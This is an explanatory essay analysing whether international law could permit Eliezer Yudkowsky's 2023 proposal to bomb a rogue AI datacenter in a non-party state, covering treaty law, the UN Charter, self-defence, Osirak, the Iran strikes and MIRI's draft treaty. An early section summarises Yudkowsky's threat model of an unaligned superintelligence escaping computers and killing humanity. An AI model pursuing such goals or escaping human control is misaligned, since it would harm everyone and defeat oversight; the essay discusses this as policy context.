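# Would it be legal to bomb a rogue datacenter? The international-law objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

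## What Yudkowsky proposed, and the rules on force between states

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He meant a large site full of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models, that defies a worldwide ban on large training runs, even if it is in a country that never joined the ban. Critics answered that a treaty cannot authorize an attack on a state that hasn't joined it, and that the Charter of the United Nations forbids the attack in any case. The strength of this objection depends on the details of the proposal and on the rules about force between states.

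### From a pause to an airstrike

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about advanced AI for about twenty years when he wrote the op-ed. He was replying to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In the letter, the institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this pause would be better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and its request was too modest.

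The danger Yudkowsky describes is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, and he called this "the obvious thing that would happen" rather than a remote chance. He argues that developers do not know how to make an AI care about human beings and cannot determine its goals from the enormous arrays of numbers inside it. An AI that didn't care about people would, in his view, use the atoms in their bodies for something else, and they could no more stop it than people from the eleventh century could defeat people from the twenty-first. He also argues that it would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences.

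Two further premises turn this fear into a demand for a worldwide ban. The first is that the initial serious attempt has to succeed. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but a failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky guessed that the research needed to get it right could take thirty years or more. The second is that one project in any country would be enough to cause the catastrophe, so in his view a ban with a single large gap would accomplish very little.

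Many AI researchers reject Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction, but the legal objection does not depend on their being right. A critic can accept the forecast and still hold that the strike would be illegal. Yudkowsky has kept to his demand. The Decoder reported that he told the New York Times he would call his later book on the subject a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down.

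The measures in the op-ed range from domestic to military. Yudkowsky began with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. If the United States moved first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He considered one exemption, for AIs that work only on biology and never train on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. States would also shut down existing large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

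Developers could avoid a ban in one country by moving to another, so Yudkowsky's next step is to make immediate multinational agreements. States would also track every GPU sold. The last step is to use force if a country outside the agreements builds a cluster anyway. Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict.

Yudkowsky left many details open, as one would expect in an op-ed. He gave no figure for the ceiling, did not define a "large" run, and did not say what body would weigh the evidence and decide that a strike was due. He also did not mention the United Nations or name any legal basis for the attack, and critics focused on this last gap.

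### What the sentences about war mean

Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal depends on intelligence that "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster. Construction is therefore the trigger, even if the country has not yet trained a dangerous model or threatened anybody. A state that joined the ban and then cheated would presumably face the same treatment, but he described a state that had never promised to comply.

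Yudkowsky meant that the coalition should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. In the outcry after publication, some people claimed that he had called for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and on 31 March he added a note to correct them.

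The nuclear risk comes from the other side's retaliation. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky asked allied nuclear countries to declare themselves "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. In an example from his note, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could kill their whole populations, and Russia starts to build one and promises a nuclear response to any attack on it. Yudkowsky argued that the three would strike regardless and should therefore tell Russia so in advance, because the worst outcome is one in which Russia expects them to back down and they do not.

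The original wording supports him. In ordinary English, "airstrike" does not mean a nuclear strike, and accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange is different from starting one. Readers still had some reason to be alarmed, because in the same passage he ranks preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But the legal question concerns a narrower proposal than the one that frightened people, namely a conventional attack, announced beforehand, on a site in a state that never accepted the ban. Yudkowsky called such a policy "extraordinary" and conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories.

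### Treaties and the states they bind

States make most international law themselves, either in treaties or through custom, which is general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard code for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the states call it. An agreement to ban large training runs would therefore be a treaty even if the states called it a pact or a memorandum, so long as they meant it to have legal force.

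A party to a treaty is a state that has agreed to be bound by it and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a non-party, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls a "third State". Yudkowsky wrote "non-signatory", a term that is common in journalism but slightly inaccurate. Many treaties require two steps: a government signs, and the state later ratifies, often after a vote at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet commit the state to its terms. It creates only a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Convention, a signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party. A state can also join by accession without ever having signed. So one country might sign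 an AI ban but remain a non-party because it failed to ratify, while another that never signed is fully bound.

Parties must perform the treaty in good faith. The treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without that state's consent, and its consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. Under the Convention, a rule that first appeared in a treaty can also bind non-parties if it has become customary international law.

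### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a treaty that nearly every state has joined, bans force between states. Members may not use or threaten force against another country's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. Most lawyers read this as covering armed force across a border in general, including a brief raid that takes no land. The ban protects "any state", so a country does not need to join any further treaty to be protected. The same rule is also part of customary international law.

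*Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute article by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, discusses whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. It lists three exceptions to the ban on force between states: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. The UN Charter provides for the last two.

Self-defence rests on Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The right is individual or collective, so other states may help the victim. A state that uses it must report at once to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary international law adds the limits of necessity and proportionality, so the defender may use force only where nothing less will do, and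 no more than the defence requires. Corn and Jensen extend the right to imminent attacks. Article 51 does not contain the word "imminent", and lawyers have argued for decades about how far ahead of an attack a state may act.

The Security Council can authorise force even when there has been no armed attack. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). "Threat to the peace" is by far the broadest of these categories, and the Charter does not define it. The Council may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. If it considers that these measures would be or have proved inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take action "by air, sea, or land forces". The drafters expected member states to place troops at the Council's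 disposal by special agreement, but no state ever concluded one, and in practice the Council authorises willing states to use their own forces.

The Charter generally bars the United Nations from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Under Article 53, regional organisations need the Security Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action, so states cannot avoid this requirement by acting as an alliance.

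A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

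Consent requires less procedure. When a government invites a foreign air force to bomb insurgents on its soil, the foreign state does not violate the ban on force towards the state that invited it. Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a widely used restatement by the UN's body of legal experts, sets out the general rule that valid consent by a state removes the wrongfulness of an act towards that state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. For example, permission for airliners to cross a country's airspace does not extend to troop transports. The state must give its consent freely and actually express it. Others may not presume consent because a sensible government would have agreed.

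How long consent lasts is less settled. The Institute of International Law's *Military assistance on request* (2011), a resolution by a private association of leading scholars, requires the state receiving help to make a fresh request in each case, even where a treaty provides for military assistance, and allows it to withdraw consent at any time. The resolution covers only help against internal unrest, including terrorism, below the level of civil war, so it is a guide to how jurists think about advance consent but does not settle the question for other kinds of force.

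A state that has suffered a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation of its own towards the offender until the offender complies. Article 50 of the International Law Commission's text excludes force from countermeasures, so they are not a further exception to the ban on force. The breach of a treaty therefore does not by itself entitle the other parties to bomb the state that broke it.

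These rules govern whether a state may use force at all. A separate body of law governs how armed forces fight once a conflict exists, including which buildings they may hit. Iran recently attacked datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some banking operators in the Emirates reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). The lawyers who analysed the attacks for Just Security did not consider whether Iran had any right to strike those countries, because the answer has no bearing on the law of armed conflict. A datacenter may therefore be a lawful target even in a war that the attacker had no right to start.

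Yudkowsky's critics say that the coalition would have no right to launch the strike. To answer them, a defender would have to show that an attack on a datacenter in a state outside the AI treaty is permitted by the treaty itself and the consent behind it, by the right of self-defence, or by a vote of the Security Council.

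## Why critics say a treaty cannot authorise a strike on a non-party

Yudkowsky wants the strike to uphold a treaty, so the treaty is the natural place to look for a legal basis. Critics say it cannot supply one. Put in order, their case has four premises:

1. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it.
2. The ban on force protects that state whether or not it joins the AI treaty.
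3. Other states cannot remove this protection by making a treaty among themselves.
4. Announcing the strike in advance may itself be an unlawful threat.

The early critics, writing in forum comments, mostly argued for the first premise. Their conclusion also depends on the others. Even if a state has no duty to stop building a datacenter, bombing the datacenter is illegal only if a further rule forbids it.

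### The state that never joined

The first premise restates Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so a country outside the AI ban would not breach it by building a GPU cluster. It would probably not breach existing international law either. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted a limit. Relying on that judgment, the Georgetown law professor David Koplow writes in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (2016) that a state may ordinarily arm itself as it likes, even if its neighbours find this threatening.

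The AI ban might still bind non-parties if it became customary international law. This would normally take years of state practice, and a country that kept objecting while the rule formed would generally be exempt. Even a customary ban would not give other states a right to bomb a country that broke it.

The argument began on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, after jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts from the op-ed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended the plan in the comments as "international treaties with teeth". David Mathers replied on 30 March 2023 that Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country building AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed, and that this was "not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another commenter knew of no treaty that authorised force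 against a non-party unless the non-party attacked first, as in a defensive alliance like NATO.

On LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, a critic compared the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and commits its other parties to do without them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, built nuclear weapons, and did not face military action for it. The comparison is a good one because the treaty has about 190 parties and deals with weapons that can destroy cities, yet does not authorise attacks on the states that stayed out. The comparison is weaker as proof of what the law forbids, since there were plenty of practical reasons not to bomb India. The critic's opponent replied that an AI ban would have to treat superintelligence as a tipping point that must never be reached, and that Security Council supervision could make a strike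 lawful. The size of the danger might well justify a stricter treaty, but that treaty would still bind only the states that joined it.

On 31 March, Daniel_Eth, another EA Forum commenter, drew a different comparison, with the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggested that its parties would retaliate, possibly with force, against a country that stayed out of the convention and then flagrantly disregarded it. He expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought smaller countries might well shut down their datacenters before anyone attacked. Bensinger agreed, and said Yudkowsky was unusual mostly for his frankness.

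This may be right as a prediction, but the law does not support it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not authorise force against anyone. Under Article VI, a party that finds another party in breach may complain to the Security Council. Koplow notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly provides for taking especially grave cases to the United Nations. A government that bombed a germ-weapons plant in a non-party could not rely on the Biological Weapons Convention and would have to plead self-defence or a Security Council vote.

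In his 31 March note to the TIME article, Yudkowsky made his concession about signatories and gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example. He agreed that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel justified as self-defence, not as treaty enforcement.

He did not give up the plan. He wrote that it would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could decide to do something extraordinary. That is a claim about what powerful states are able to do, and it leaves open whether they would be breaking the law.

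### Why other states cannot waive the ban on force

The second premise is hard to dispute. Koplow stresses that the ban on force covers dictatorships and heavily armed states along with everyone else.

According to the legal scholar Marc Weller, whom Koplow cites, states have not accepted a narrow reading of Article 2(4) that bans force only when it is used against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". A defender of the strike might rely on that reading, because destroying one building takes no land and topples no government. Advocates of humanitarian intervention have made the same argument for wars to stop atrocities, without much success.

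The parties to the AI treaty could not lift the protection by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the Charter gives a member's obligations under the Charter priority over conflicting obligations under any other agreement. Normally the later of two treaties on the same subject prevails between states that have joined both, but the Vienna Convention makes an express exception for Article 103, so a later AI treaty would not displace the Charter.

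The ban on force is also widely held to be a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, a rule that no treaty can set aside. The bans on slavery and genocide are the usual examples. A treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not let them remove the offending clause and keep the rest. A badly drafted airstrike clause could therefore void the whole treaty, including its limits on computing power. Koplow notes, however, that there is no authoritative list of peremptory norms, that some writers doubt the whole idea, and that the International Court of Justice had not applied the doctrine in any detail when he wrote.

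Critics of a strike on a non-party can make their case without either rule. The right not to be attacked belongs to the non-party, so other states cannot sign it away. If Canada and France agreed that France may bomb Brazil, their agreement would not change Brazil's rights.

### Announcing the strike in advance

Yudkowsky wants the coalition to say beforehand what would make it use force, and he blames both world wars on a lack of such clarity. But the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so the announcement needs its own legal basis.

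In *'All Options Are on the Table'*, a study of nuclear threats, Hood and Cormier (2026) define a threat as an explicit or implied promise to use force. Under their test, it falls under the ban on threats of force if it is credible and the state making it has communicated it to a specific target. The bar for credibility is low, since the target only needs good reason to believe that the other side is seriously considering an attack. Such a threat is lawful only if the use of force would be, a rule the International Court of Justice laid down in 1996.

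The ban on threats covers only those with a specific target, which gives the coalition some leeway. Hood and Cormier conclude that most nuclear deterrence policies fall outside the ban because they address the world at large. A treaty clause warning that the parties will destroy any rogue datacenter, wherever it is, might fall outside it for the same reason. But context can show that a general warning is aimed at particular states. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin warned "any potential aggressor" of ominous consequences, and Hood and Cormier read this as a threat to the NATO states because those were the states he wanted to keep out of the war. If only one or two countries outside the AI treaty could build a large cluster, the target of a general warning would also be obvious.

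Yudkowsky's own example, the warning to Russia, is a credible threat to a named state, so it does not depend on context. Hood and Cormier discuss a similar case from 2016, when the United States answered a North Korean nuclear test by flying a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea and publicly called the flight a response to North Korea's provocation. They judge this an unlawful threat because the test was neither an armed attack nor evidence that one was imminent. In the ordinary sense of "armed attack", building a datacenter is further from one than testing a bomb is.

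The fourth premise therefore depends on the others. A coalition could lawfully announce a strike if it had the right to carry it out, but without that right it would breach the Charter as soon as it warned Russia, even if Russia backed down and no strike took place.

### Consent in advance to a veto-proof body

The best treaty-based reply relies on consent. A state can permit foreign forces to fight on its territory, so perhaps it can also permit force against itself. Koplow developed this idea for two imagined treaties, one to abolish nuclear weapons and one to stop mass atrocities. He was concerned that nuclear powers would not disarm if a cheater, or a cheater's ally, could veto enforcement in the Security Council. The American financier Bernard Baruch had made the same point in 1946, when he presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations and insisted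 that no veto should protect violators.

Under Koplow's scheme, the parties would create a new organisation with the power to order military action against a party that broke the treaty. An order would probably need more than a simple majority, but no single state could block it. The organisation would try diplomacy and sanctions first unless they were clearly futile. Any operation would have to end once it had enforced the treaty, and could not grow into regime change or a lasting occupation.

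This appears to conflict with Article 103 and with the peremptory character of the ban on force. Koplow answers that force to which a state has consented is not force "against" that state in the sense of Article 2(4), so there is no conflict with the Charter. He points out that states may validly give up much more. East Germany dissolved itself into the Federal Republic in 1990, and Liechtenstein has handed important parts of its foreign affairs to Switzerland. He adds that the same reasoning would not legalise genocide by treaty, because lack of consent is part of what makes force against a state unlawful, whereas a state's consent has no bearing on whether a genocide is lawful.

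It is odd for a state to consent to an attack on itself, because a state that really consents has no reason to resist. Koplow's explanation is that one government joins the treaty and a later one builds the forbidden weapons, then objects when the bombers come. The scheme works only if the first government's consent remains valid despite the later government's objection.

He admits that this permanence is the hardest part of his argument. Most modern arms-control treaties let a state leave if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger, typically with three or six months' notice. The Institute of International Law's resolution on military assistance requires a new request in each case, though it deals with a different use of force. Louise Doswald-Beck, one of the scholars Koplow cites, rejects the analogy with states that dissolve themselves, arguing that international law has no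 rule against mergers but a strong principle against force.

Past practice gives Koplow mixed support. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to act to restore the constitutional settlement in Cyprus. Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974, and speakers in the Security Council debates generally condemned the interference without fundamentally challenging the treaty. The United States relied partly on the canal treaties to justify invading Panama in 1989. Louis Henkin argued that any treaty permitting such an invasion would be void, while David Wippman thought Panama could validly give a limited consent of this kind. In a 2002 protocol, the African Union claims a right to intervene in member states over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but it had not formally used that right when Koplow wrote. Koplow concludes that his own scheme would be lawful but calls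 it "a close case".

Koplow says the organisation he proposes could use force only against states that had chosen to become parties. The Security Council or "the affected community of nations" would still have to deal with holdouts, much as they do now. He expects few holdouts, because he doubts that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons could take effect while many states refused to join.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States invoked the charter of the Organization of American States to justify a naval "quarantine" of Cuba. The international lawyer Quincy Wright observed that a resolution of that body might justify action against Cuba, which had in effect consented by being a member, but could not justify force against the Soviet ships the quarantine was meant to stop, because the Soviet Union had never joined. On this reasoning, a coalition might lawfully bomb a secret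 cluster in a country that had accepted the AI ban and its enforcement terms, but the treaty could not authorise the airstrikes Yudkowsky describes, which would hit "a country outside the agreement".

### Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement

Two and a half years after the op-ed, four MIRI researchers filled in much of the detail it lacked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above a trillion trillion (10^24) computing operations. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

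Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement allows any party, even acting alone, to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The party needs "credible evidence" that someone is working to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to start. The target can be a government or a private group, even in a country that has not joined the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures must come first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

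The acting party must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If the Council finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require extra monitoring of the acting party, make that party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it.

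This arrangement is looser than Koplow's, in which an organisation would vote before anyone attacked. Under Article XII, a single government can weigh the evidence, strike, and face review afterwards. The draft requires consensus in the Executive Council for challenge inspections and amendments. If the review also needs consensus to find misuse, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, which would restore the veto Koplow wanted to escape.

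Under the non-reprisal clause in paragraph 8, the parties do not regard measured Protective Actions by another party as provocative, and do not respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements are not "an act of aggression or justification for the use of force". The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a more firmly worded version, *Article XII*. It says the parties "shall not" undertake reprisals, and it requires the Executive Council to report on each action to a conference of all the parties.

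Such a clause could be useful between parties. If the United States destroyed a hidden cluster in a smaller country that had joined, that country would already have promised not to hit back, and its allies in the coalition would have promised not to retaliate for it. China and the United States would both know this, so a raid on a third country would be less likely to grow into a war between them. If Koplow is right about advance consent, the clause might also help make the raid lawful towards the country it hits. It still could not settle the matter for the Security Council, which decides for itself under the Charter whether an act of aggression has occurred.

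A non-party has made none of these promises. It could treat the raid as an armed attack, defend itself, ask other countries for help and demand reparation. The clause covers only what "Parties" regard and agree, so it does not purport to prevent any of this. The paragraph that authorises the strikes also permits action against a non-party whose activities are "in violation of" certain articles, but a state cannot violate articles that do not bind it. Describing the forbidden activity directly would fix the wording, but the non-party still would not have consented.

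In their commentary on Article XII, Scher and colleagues do not explain how the treaty could make it lawful to strike a state that never joined. They say they made the threat explicit, where similar agreements leave it implicit, to strengthen deterrence and add safeguards against misuse. The article cites self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, but whether parties have that right does not depend on an AI treaty. Elsewhere they write that no agreement can prevent a party from taking the protective actions it thinks its security requires. Like Yudkowsky's "extraordinary", this is an observation about power. They also expect nearly all states to join, because the United States and China could press them to and because members could go on using AI chips under supervision.

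The objection is less clear-cut for a state that joins and later leaves. Article XV of the draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it leaves, the state can still be subject to Protective Actions. An advocate could follow Koplow's reasoning and argue that the state's consent still applies because it accepted this term when it joined, though the same article gives it the right to leave.

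Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had already withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the resolution did not authorise an attack, and the Council drew its authority from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea as a UN member.

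## Whether self-defence or the Security Council could make the strike lawful

The AI treaty cannot authorise a strike on a non-party, so its defenders must rely on the UN Charter's two exceptions, self-defence and Security Council authorisation. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence in Article XII of the treaty, arguing that superintelligence anywhere on Earth would threaten every party and that the scale and speed of the danger "may require pre-emptive actions". But the scale of a threat does not by itself bring it within Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence.

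### What counts as an armed attack

Lawyers disagree about when the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 allow a state to use force. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarised, describes three positions. The strictest allows force only once an attack has happened. The second, which the United States and many other governments take, also allows force when an attack is imminent. The third lets a state act against dangers it expects later, especially dangers to its existence, but Milanovic says most international lawyers find this position "legally untenable".

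The classic test for anticipatory self-defence comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces from Canada burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *How Nuclear Weapons Change the Doctrine of Self-Defense* (Weise, 2012) uses two examples to separate anticipatory from preventive force. Striking enemy troops as they mass on the border is anticipatory, while bombing a plant because a hostile neighbour has learned to enrich uranium is preventive. Preventive force is generally thought illegal because there is still time to settle the matter peacefully.

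A half-built GPU cluster is much more like the uranium plant. Scher and colleagues call their actions "pre-emptive", which lawyers normally reserve for imminent attacks. But under Article XII, a party may act if someone "imminently intends to conduct activities" aimed at developing superintelligence. The article therefore requires that the work be about to start, whereas the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack.

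Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about ordinary strategic rivalry, so a defender of the strike can fairly object that they never considered an AI that kills everyone.

### Stretching the rule for superintelligence

The imminence rule assumes that a state can see an attack coming and still stop it. Weise argues that this fails for nuclear weapons, because once a hostile state has the bomb, attacking it risks a nuclear war. Anticipatory force becomes legal only when it is too late to be much use. In April 2026, the State Department's Legal Adviser similarly argued that the "last effective opportunity" to stop a nuclear attack by a rogue regime comes before the regime has the weapon. His statement is reproduced in the Jewish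 Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

If Yudkowsky's premises are right, the argument for striking before an attack is stronger for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. Governments have deterred nuclear powers for decades, but he does not think anyone could deter a superintelligence, and a state that waited for the attack would have no one left to defend. The last chance to act might come before training finishes, or even before the datacenter has power.

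Weise proposes letting states attack nuclear facilities preventively if the nuclear activity breaks international law, the attacker is specifically threatened, the attacker is keeping its own non-proliferation and disarmament promises, and the Security Council has failed to act after the attacker took its case there. A coalition that had stopped its own large training runs could meet the last two conditions. It would struggle with the first two, because a state outside the treaty breaks no law by building a datacenter, and the danger would threaten everybody rather than the coalition specifically. Weise also limits her proposal to nuclear weapons and presents it as a change to the accepted reading of the Charter.

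The main difficulty with extending self-defence further is that nobody in Yudkowsky's scenario is planning an attack. The government building the datacenter presumably wants wealth or power, and its members would die along with everyone else. A badly run nuclear reactor can also kill people across a border, but running one is not an armed attack on the neighbours. Ordinary anticipatory self-defence might apply if a government were instead training an AI to cripple another country's power grid and were about to use it.

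The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow a state to plead necessity, which requires no attacker, if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Necessity fits Yudkowsky's fear better than self-defence does. However, the articles exclude the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, and most lawyers count the ban on aggressive force among those.

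The odds are also disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans. That risk is alarming enough to justify a treaty, but the estimate covers the technology as a whole. A government ordering an airstrike would need to know what a particular cluster would produce, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous.

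Finally, any state could invoke the stretched rule of self-defence. The international lawyer Thomas Franck, whom Weise cites, thought it absurd to make a state wait until it is attacked, but equally absurd to let each state decide for itself when to strike first, since nothing would then remain of the ban on force. Many of the world's largest AI datacenters are in the United States. If building one justifies self-defence, Russia or Iran could bomb a datacenter in Virginia today and cite Yudkowsky's forecast as justification. Weise's requirement that attackers keep their own promises would rule out an attack by a country that was racing to build the same thing, but not by one with no AI industry.

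### Osirak

Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's raid of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without the raid, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A critic on the EA Forum thought Israel had been right to attack but denied that the raid was a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it.

The Security Council agreed with the critic about the law. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future, and found Iraq entitled to redress. The Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour.

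In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), a former US government lawyer quotes the American reasoning that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. The United States had seen no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. A GPU cluster seems to be at most such a capacity.

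Yudkowsky's proposal differs from Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq in ways that help him. The Council noted in 1981 that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, that the International Atomic Energy Agency had testified that its safeguards there were working, and that Israel had not joined the treaty. In the AI case, the attackers would have accepted the limits they were enforcing, and the target would be an uninspected site. The Council might well pass a milder resolution for these reasons. But the strike would still not be a response to an armed attack, and the lack of one was the American objection in 1981.

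Historians dispute whether the raid slowed Iraq down. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it also forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her account matters for the legal test of necessity, because it is hard to call a strike necessary if it leads the target to try harder and hide its work better.

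### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues also cite the attacks of June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a record of concealing nuclear work, but Ali Khan points out in JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* that the treaty gives no country authority to attack a party that breaks it. Israel and the United States therefore had to plead self-defence.

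The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called this claim "legally unfounded" and the bombing aggression. Lawyers also disagreed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israel's campaign as a lawful response to an imminent attack, while the institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the strikes do not qualify as self-defence. Milanovic thought Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal".

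On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a much larger campaign. The American ambassador defended it in the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026) as self-defence of both the United States and Israel. He listed Iranian hostility going back to the embassy seizure of 1979, attacks by armed groups that Iran supports, and Iran's missile and nuclear programmes. In April the Legal Adviser's statement put more weight on the argument that the United States, Israel and Iran were still fighting an earlier armed conflict that had never ended. On this view the United States and Israel did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, and the Legal Adviser wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

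More than a hundred US-based international law experts rejected the American case in a letter in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). They found a clear violation of the Charter and no evidence of an imminent threat. David Koplow, who devised the scheme for advance consent to a veto-proof body, signed the letter. The former government lawyer at Just Security objected that the theory of a continuing conflict confuses the rules for fighting a war with the rules for starting one. The lawyer also noted that the US Secretary of Defense had announced a ceasefire after the June 2025 strikes.

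Even if the American argument is sound, it gives Yudkowsky's proposal little support. The United States could at least cite Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, whereas a country that has only built a datacenter has attacked nobody. The "last effective opportunity" passage would help him more, but the Legal Adviser put it in a footnote about nuclear-armed missiles in the hands of a "self-avowedly hostile actor" and did not rely on it to justify the war.

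### Why more strikes do not change the rule

Even if powerful states keep bombing nuclear sites, that practice becomes customary law only if states generally accept it as lawful. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice explained that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule, it confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is valid.

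In the case of Iran, the United States argued that it was already in a conflict and was helping an ally. It did not claim a general right to destroy dangerous facilities in peacetime, and according to Just Security it has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal doctrine. Even to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it relied on Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, noted that Australia, Germany and France explicitly or implicitly supported Israel's claim of self-defence in 2025 without clarifying its legal basis, and warned that such statements could normalise preventive force. That is a real possibility over time, but vague support from some governments, while others protested, is well short of general acceptance. And if the ban on force is peremptory, only a new norm of the same rank can modify it.

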